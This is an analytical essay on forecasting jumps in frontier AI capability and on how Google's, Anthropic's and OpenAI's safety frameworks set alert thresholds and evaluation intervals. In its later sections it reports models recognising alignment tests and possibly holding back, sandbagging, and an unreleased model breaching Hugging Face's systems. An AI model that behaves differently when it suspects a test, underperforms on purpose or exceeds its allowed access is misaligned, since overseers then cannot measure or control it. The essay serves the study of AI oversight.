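METR's graph of Anthropic's index included unreleased models and showed a recent trend of about 29 points a year, roughly twice the old rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, redrew the graph with different sets of models and found that a one-off jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. According to dprkay, METR argues against a jump with no change in slope. There are too few models to tell how much of the gain came from a jump and how much from faster growth.

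Anthropic's acceleration also appears on Epoch's public index, so internal benchmarks don't fully explain it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's slope on that index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The earlier change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through problems at length. Anthropic may have got the same benefit later, in which case its growth should settle at the new rate. If AI systems are increasingly speeding up their own development, its growth should keep getting steeper.

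The companies' separate histories also make the industry trend harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that, across all developers, the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. A frontier made up of each year's best model can rise steadily as the lead passes from one developer to another, even if each developer's own trend has had a break.

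Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic's research has accelerated but disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. METR attributed 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli argues that more productive researchers would give Anthropic a reason to buy more compute for experiments, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share below 50%. In his model, if researchers' output and the compute for experiments both double, progress also doubles, with 55% of the increase (on a log scale) due to output. But if Anthropic bought the compute because of AI, it would be reasonable to credit AI with some of the compute's contribution too.

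In a brief of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on its public index. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch described the new score as above the earlier trend. A week later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. These scores can't be compared with Anthropic's own index. The best score on Epoch's index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. But Epoch's confidence interval for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, was nearly 7 points wide. If the newest models' intervals are similar, the gain alone is weak evidence of a break in the trend.

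A record score on the index also doesn't guarantee a matching change in practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that an unreleased model from November scored well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's index. Together with METR's analysis, this makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview's score was just measurement error. A larger class of model probably explains part of the original jump. Later growth has also been faster, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of the speedup is due to AI-assisted research.

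### Loss and compute as alternatives

If benchmarks keep saturating, forecasters could instead track pre-training loss, which has no such ceiling. In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that this loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

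This break may be partly an artifact as well. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI's sample was small, and the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so the change could have hidden progress at that point, but it would not explain a fall that began two years later.

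The break could also be real but come from delayed progress, which looks like faster research when it arrives. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once.

Epoch's index and METR's MCI show no matching break, which is less surprising once one sees how much loss leaves out. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He points out that pre-training loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models:

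| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which has the lowest loss. Du and colleagues found that equal loss means equal ability, but they studied models trained in the same way, without this later stage of training. A graph of capability against loss would show a large jump at o3, though the jump came from a change in training that the horizontal axis does not measure.

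Training compute has the same weakness. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, though he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心 reports that, at about the same time, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would match one trained two years earlier with 1.8 × 10^27. A forecaster who compared the two by raw compute would see a 36-fold anomaly even if progress had been steady.

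Forecasters usually account for better training methods by plotting scores against "effective compute", which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency. But if they infer that gain from the new model's own score, the model will fit the trend whatever it scores, and the plot can't reveal a jump. A fairer way is to train small models with the old and new methods and measure the gain before the large model exists. This estimate can still be wrong, because a method may help a large model more or less than it helped the small ones.

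## What company early-warning systems can rely on

A developer has to decide how to handle a new model before anyone can tell whether its high score reflects a jump in ability or noise. The largest developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add when a model acquires those abilities. A framework gives early warning only if its tests detect warning signs while the model is still some way short of being dangerous.

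### From a test result to a safeguard

Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm. It then sets a capability threshold, called a critical capability level, at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause such harm. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to each level, using tools and computing budgets meant to reflect what people will later build with the model.

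Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how near the danger is and draws up a response plan, which usually includes tighter security for the model's weights and safeguards against misuse. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release.

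If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level, the response plan may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense if the first setting was too cautious, but a team under pressure to release a model could also change the threshold to dismiss a correct alert.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, for abilities that could cause "significant" but not "severe" harm. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the new levels should help Google spot less extreme risks sooner. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and awareness of being watched or tested, and is reached when Google can no longer rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control.

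*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes tracked levels from alert thresholds. A model at a tracked level can already do some harm and needs safeguards for it, while a model at an alert threshold may only be approaching a critical level. For cyberattacks, Google has set no tracked level, so the alert threshold is the only formal step before the critical level.

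### How often Anthropic and OpenAI check

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. This schedule doesn't determine how often Anthropic tests.

Anthropic used to have a numerical margin, the sixfold "scaling buffer" in its 2023 policy, which also called for tests every three months. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), a 2024 review found that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, an assumption that a jump would break.

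OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Under this framework, the company tests each new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards do not cover. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, the company also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

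| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular check | Before a new frontier model's first external release | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Before each covered deployment, plus a six-monthly decision on updating reports |
| Trigger for an extra check | A later version is materially better, in a way that could undermine the case for its safety | Release of a significantly more capable model, or discovery that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | An updated model, or reason to believe that the risk has materially changed |
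| Stated margin | A "safety buffer", with no size given in the procedure | No number | "Appropriate safety margins", with no number |

Unlike Google, OpenAI sets the "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests at scores which suggest that a model may already have reached a capability threshold. The tests therefore give early warning only if OpenAI sets those scores cautiously. OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, but does not define "likely".

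These rules may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, the company was still working on a framework for documenting safety before training runs.

### How large the margin has to be

An alert threshold works only if no model can get from just below it to the capability threshold before the next check. The margin this requires has three parts. Let A be the alert threshold and T the capability threshold, on the same scale. A model that scores just below A sets off no alarm, but its true ability may be higher than its score by a measurement error e. Before the next check, ability grows at the usual rate g for a time t, and may also jump by an unexpected amount s. The developer needs

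A + e + gt + s < T,

so the margin T − A must be larger than

gt + s + e.

Anthropic's capability index can illustrate the margin, although Anthropic does not define its weapons thresholds as points on it. The old trend was 13.6 points a year, so expected growth over half a year is 6.8 points. Adding the largest surprise in that series, Mythos Preview at 5.8 points above the trend, brings the margin to 12.6 points. If scores can be 3 points too low, the margin rises to 15.6.

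| Time between checks | Margin at 13.6 points a year | Margin at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| 6 months | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| 12 months | 19.4 | 34.8 |

These figures leave out measurement error. The right-hand column uses the faster growth that METR reported for Anthropic's index in October 2026. At that rate, six months of ordinary growth would add 14.5 points, more than the 12.6-point margin. A developer therefore has to recalculate the margin when the trend changes, and the first sign of a change is often a single ambiguous score.

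Testing twice as often reduces the margin by only about a quarter, from 12.6 to 9.2 points, because a single model can bring a surprise however often the company tests. Testing more often can also make each test worse. After one round of tests finished three days late, Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. At the old growth rate, the longer interval adds 3.4 points to the required margin. The change is worthwhile if the extra time reveals more than that in ability that a rushed test would have missed.

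The formula also may leave too little time to respond, because it ensures only that the alarm goes off before the model passes T. If safeguards take three months to build and development continues meanwhile, the developer needs another 3.4 points of margin at the old rate, or 7.3 at the faster one.

A developer that tests every model before release can avoid some of this by holding a dangerous model back until the safeguards are ready. But a model can do harm before release. Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People may also find better ways to use a model after release, so OpenAI treats the result of any single capability test as a lower bound.

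The size of the surprise is the weakest part of the estimate, because 5.8 points is the largest gap among only nine models and a tenth could exceed it. A developer could allow for twice the largest surprise so far, which would give a margin of 18.4 points, but the decision to double it would be a judgement about risk rather than a measurement.

### When one dangerous skill improves faster than the index

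Even a wide margin between the alert threshold and the capability threshold can give too little warning if success on a dangerous task rises steeply with general ability. Suppose the chance of success follows the same logistic formula that capability indices use for benchmark scores, where D is the index score at which a model succeeds half the time and k is the steepness. If a developer sets its alert threshold at 20% success and its capability threshold at 50%, the two are log 4 / k, or about 1.4/k, apart on the index.

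| Steepness k | Index points from 20% to 50% success | Time at 13.6 points a year | Success rate 12.6 points below D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 | 12 months | 22% |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 5 months | 4% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 months | 0.2% |

At a steepness of 0.1, the gap between success rates of 20% and 50% is larger than the required 12.6 points, so checks every six months are enough. At a steepness of 0.5, ordinary growth crosses the gap in less than three months, so a developer that tests every six months could easily see a success rate near zero at one check and well above 50% at the next, even if the index rose as expected.

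The developer could instead set the alarm on the index itself, 12.6 points below D. But it would have to know D in advance, and in the steepest case the model would succeed only 0.2% of the time when the alarm should go off. A test of 100 runs would then have an 83% chance of showing no successes. Tasks with many steps, where any one error causes failure, tend to have steep curves like this.

The steepness can also change between models. Training that concentrates on one skill may improve it far more than expected from the general index, as happened when Mythos Preview became much better at writing exploits. A developer therefore needs an alarm for each dangerous skill, preferably based on separate steps of the task or on success with hints, because those scores rise earlier. The general index is still useful for deciding when to run the more expensive tests.

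### Errors that delay an alarm and errors that set it off

Most measurement problems in early-warning tests make a model look less capable than it is, so they delay the alarm. A few can also cause false alarms.

| Problem | Effect on the alarm | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scoring | Delay | Rescore the saved outputs by steps completed |
| Too few trials | Delay or false alarm | Repeat the tests that scored near the alert threshold |
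| Unlucky training run | Delay for later models | Compare repeated runs of small models |
| Lucky training run | Correct alarm for this model, but a misleading trend | Compare repeated runs of small models |
| Weak elicitation | Delay | Retry some failed tasks with better tools and a larger budget |
| Saturated test | False alarm or delay, depending on the threshold | Add a few tasks that no model has solved |
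| Model recognises the test | Usually delay | Compare results with and without signs of recognition |

Coarse scoring is the easiest problem to check for because the evaluator already has the outputs. When a model completes an attack that earlier models completed only in part, a pass-or-fail alarm is correct but late, because pass-or-fail scoring doesn't count partial progress.

Running too few trials can cause both missed alarms and false alarms. Suppose the alert threshold is 20% success and the evaluator runs the task ten times, so two successes set off the alarm. A model with a true success rate of 30% will fail to set it off 15% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 10% will set it off 26% of the time. With 100 runs and an alarm at 20 successes, both errors fall to about 1% or less. Evaluators can save money by adding runs only when the first result is close to the threshold.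 Doing so won't help when the true rate is far below what ten runs can detect, so evaluators still need to report an upper limit on the plausible success rate when a model scores zero.

If a model gains a dangerous ability through a lucky training run, an alarm about that model is correct, because the model really has the ability. But the run doesn't show that every model of that size will have it, or that progress has sped up. An unlucky run is more dangerous, because it can make the ability seem further away than it is. Repeating small training runs can show how much depends on luck, but only for abilities that small models can learn.

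With weak elicitation, an early-warning system can miss a dangerous capability until someone finds a better method. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing with its highest settings and with versions of the model that rarely refuse. If a better scaffold sharply raises the score on a few failed tasks, the earlier result was too low, and the evaluator should retest the previous model with that scaffold too.

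Outsiders may also try harder than the developer did. Google makes an exception for AI research because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort than it does into using models for that purpose. It may therefore judge that risk partly by how much its own research has sped up.

The effect of a saturated test depends on where the capability threshold lies. If the test is easier than the dangerous task, a perfect score cannot rule out danger, and a developer that treats every such model as dangerous will raise some false alarms. If the developer instead uses the test to follow progress towards a higher threshold, scores stop rising and the developer may never be warned. On the first problem, OpenAI notes that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. A few harder tasks are enough to show whether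 the newest model is just above the test's ceiling or far above it.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use if the model can tell the two apart. In its December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine what a model chooses to do. A model that suspects a test may not behave differently, but if it does, the results mostly show how it behaves when suspicious, with few other cases for comparison. At that rate, a test with 500 cases would include only 20 in which the model did not consider the possibility, and those 20 may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being more realistic.

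Changes in how often models recognise tests can distort a trend. Suppose a model completes 60% of dangerous tasks when it does not recognise that it is being tested and 50% when it does, because it sometimes holds back. If it recognises the test in 20% of cases, it scores 58%. Its successor is 5 points better in both situations but recognises the test in 96% of cases, so it scores 55.4% and seems less capable. If the evaluators then make the test more realistic and the recognition rate falls back to 20%, the same model scores 63%, an apparent jump of nearly 8 points.

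Evaluators should report how often the model recognizes that it is being tested alongside its score, and treat a large change in that rate as a change in the test. For models that deliberately underperform (sandbagging), OpenAI proposes either finding elicitation methods that overcome it or using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could score. An upper estimate raises more false alarms but doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own recommended standard for misaligned AI, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

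### Why developers rely on judgement

None of the three companies relies on a test score alone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google says its assessments often involve subjective analysis because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. OpenAI weighs all the available evidence, including how sound the evaluations were. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. In February 2026, it reported that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

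Judgement is useful because a fixed rule cannot detect an artifact. If someone improves the scaffold or repairs a faulty test, an expert can see why the score jumped, but a rule based only on the score would count the jump as progress by the model. OpenAI gives a broader reason in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It wants safety arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but expects them to be hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

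But a company can use the same discretion to explain away a real warning. For example, one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to become twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the increase. METR's figures suggest that Anthropic's index has been rising at about twice its old rate. Whether that meets the threshold depends partly on whether analysts see a one-off jump or faster growth, and on how much of the change they credit to AI.

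Outside reviewers have mostly criticised the frameworks for leaving too much unspecified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 LessWrong post, objects that the framework gives no details of the capability evaluations and that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. In 2026, a GovAI researcher welcomed Google's tracked levels but found the one for stealth vague, with no indication of which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. The researcher also notes that Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree.

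An alarm's usefulness also depends on what the company will do when it goes off. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original policy included a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic has since separated its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one company paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. That may be true, but the change makes the consequences of an alarm less certain.

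Before a test, companies could write down which score will count as an alarm and what evidence would justify overruling it. This would limit the misuse of judgement while keeping its benefits. OpenAI already sets its indicative thresholds in advance. External review would also help, but Anthropic requires it only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests it.

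All companies could also come to share some thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure derived from a model's loss, alongside other tests. The other tests would be essential, because a threshold based only on loss would have missed o3's large gain over GPT-4o.

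### Whether to act on an ambiguous jump

When a score is unexpectedly high and nobody yet knows why, a developer can weigh the cost of responding to a false alarm against the harm of ignoring a real jump. If a response costs c and would prevent expected harm h if the jump is real, it is worthwhile when the probability of a real jump exceeds c/h. Suppose h is $1 billion. A week of further tests that costs $1 million and would reveal the danger in time is worthwhile above a probability of 0.1%, extra safeguards that cost $50 million above 5%, and a pause that costs $300 million above 30%. A developer can therefore start with cheap, reversible steps while the evidence is weak and go further only if it gets stronger.

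Coarse scoring, weak elicitation and models recognising that they are being tested usually lower scores, so a surprisingly high score was often achieved despite them. This is another reason to act on such a score, but it is a weaker one if the evaluators have just improved their methods, because the score may then reflect an ability that earlier models already had.

OpenAI faced such a decision in August 2026. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, had reached only the High threshold for cybersecurity. After a few days of tests on an unreleased model, Astra, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security, monitored all of Astra's work as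 an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements.

On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company had rated the model Critical based on further evaluations. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, it would have worked on a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. But one correct alarm is weak evidence of how often such alarms are wrong. This alarm was also closer to detection than to early warning, since Astra may well have already passed the threshold when it went off.

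The first argument against acting on an ambiguous score is that it delays work and costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, and a longer hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company was responding to the Hugging Face breach as well as to Astra, so the ambiguous score alone doesn't account for these measures. Still, they show that a serious response is disruptive and expensive even for a large company. A developer that responded this way to every unusual score would soon face pressure to raise its thresholds.

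Some unusual scores will occur by chance. If a company tests each model for 20 dangerous skills, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm per model. Requiring a fresh test to confirm any alarm before a major response would reduce that chance to about 5%, provided the errors in the two tests were unrelated. A shared flaw, such as a leaked answer key, would distort both results.

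As tests saturate, companies will be unable to rule out more and more thresholds, whether or not their models have reached them. Treating "cannot rule out" as "crossed" would then trigger a warning for every new model. Giving them all strong safeguards may be sensible, but the warnings would no longer show which model was a jump in capability. A developer can limit this problem by stating, when it first responds, what further evidence would lead it to relax the safeguards, and by building harder tests that could supply that evidence.
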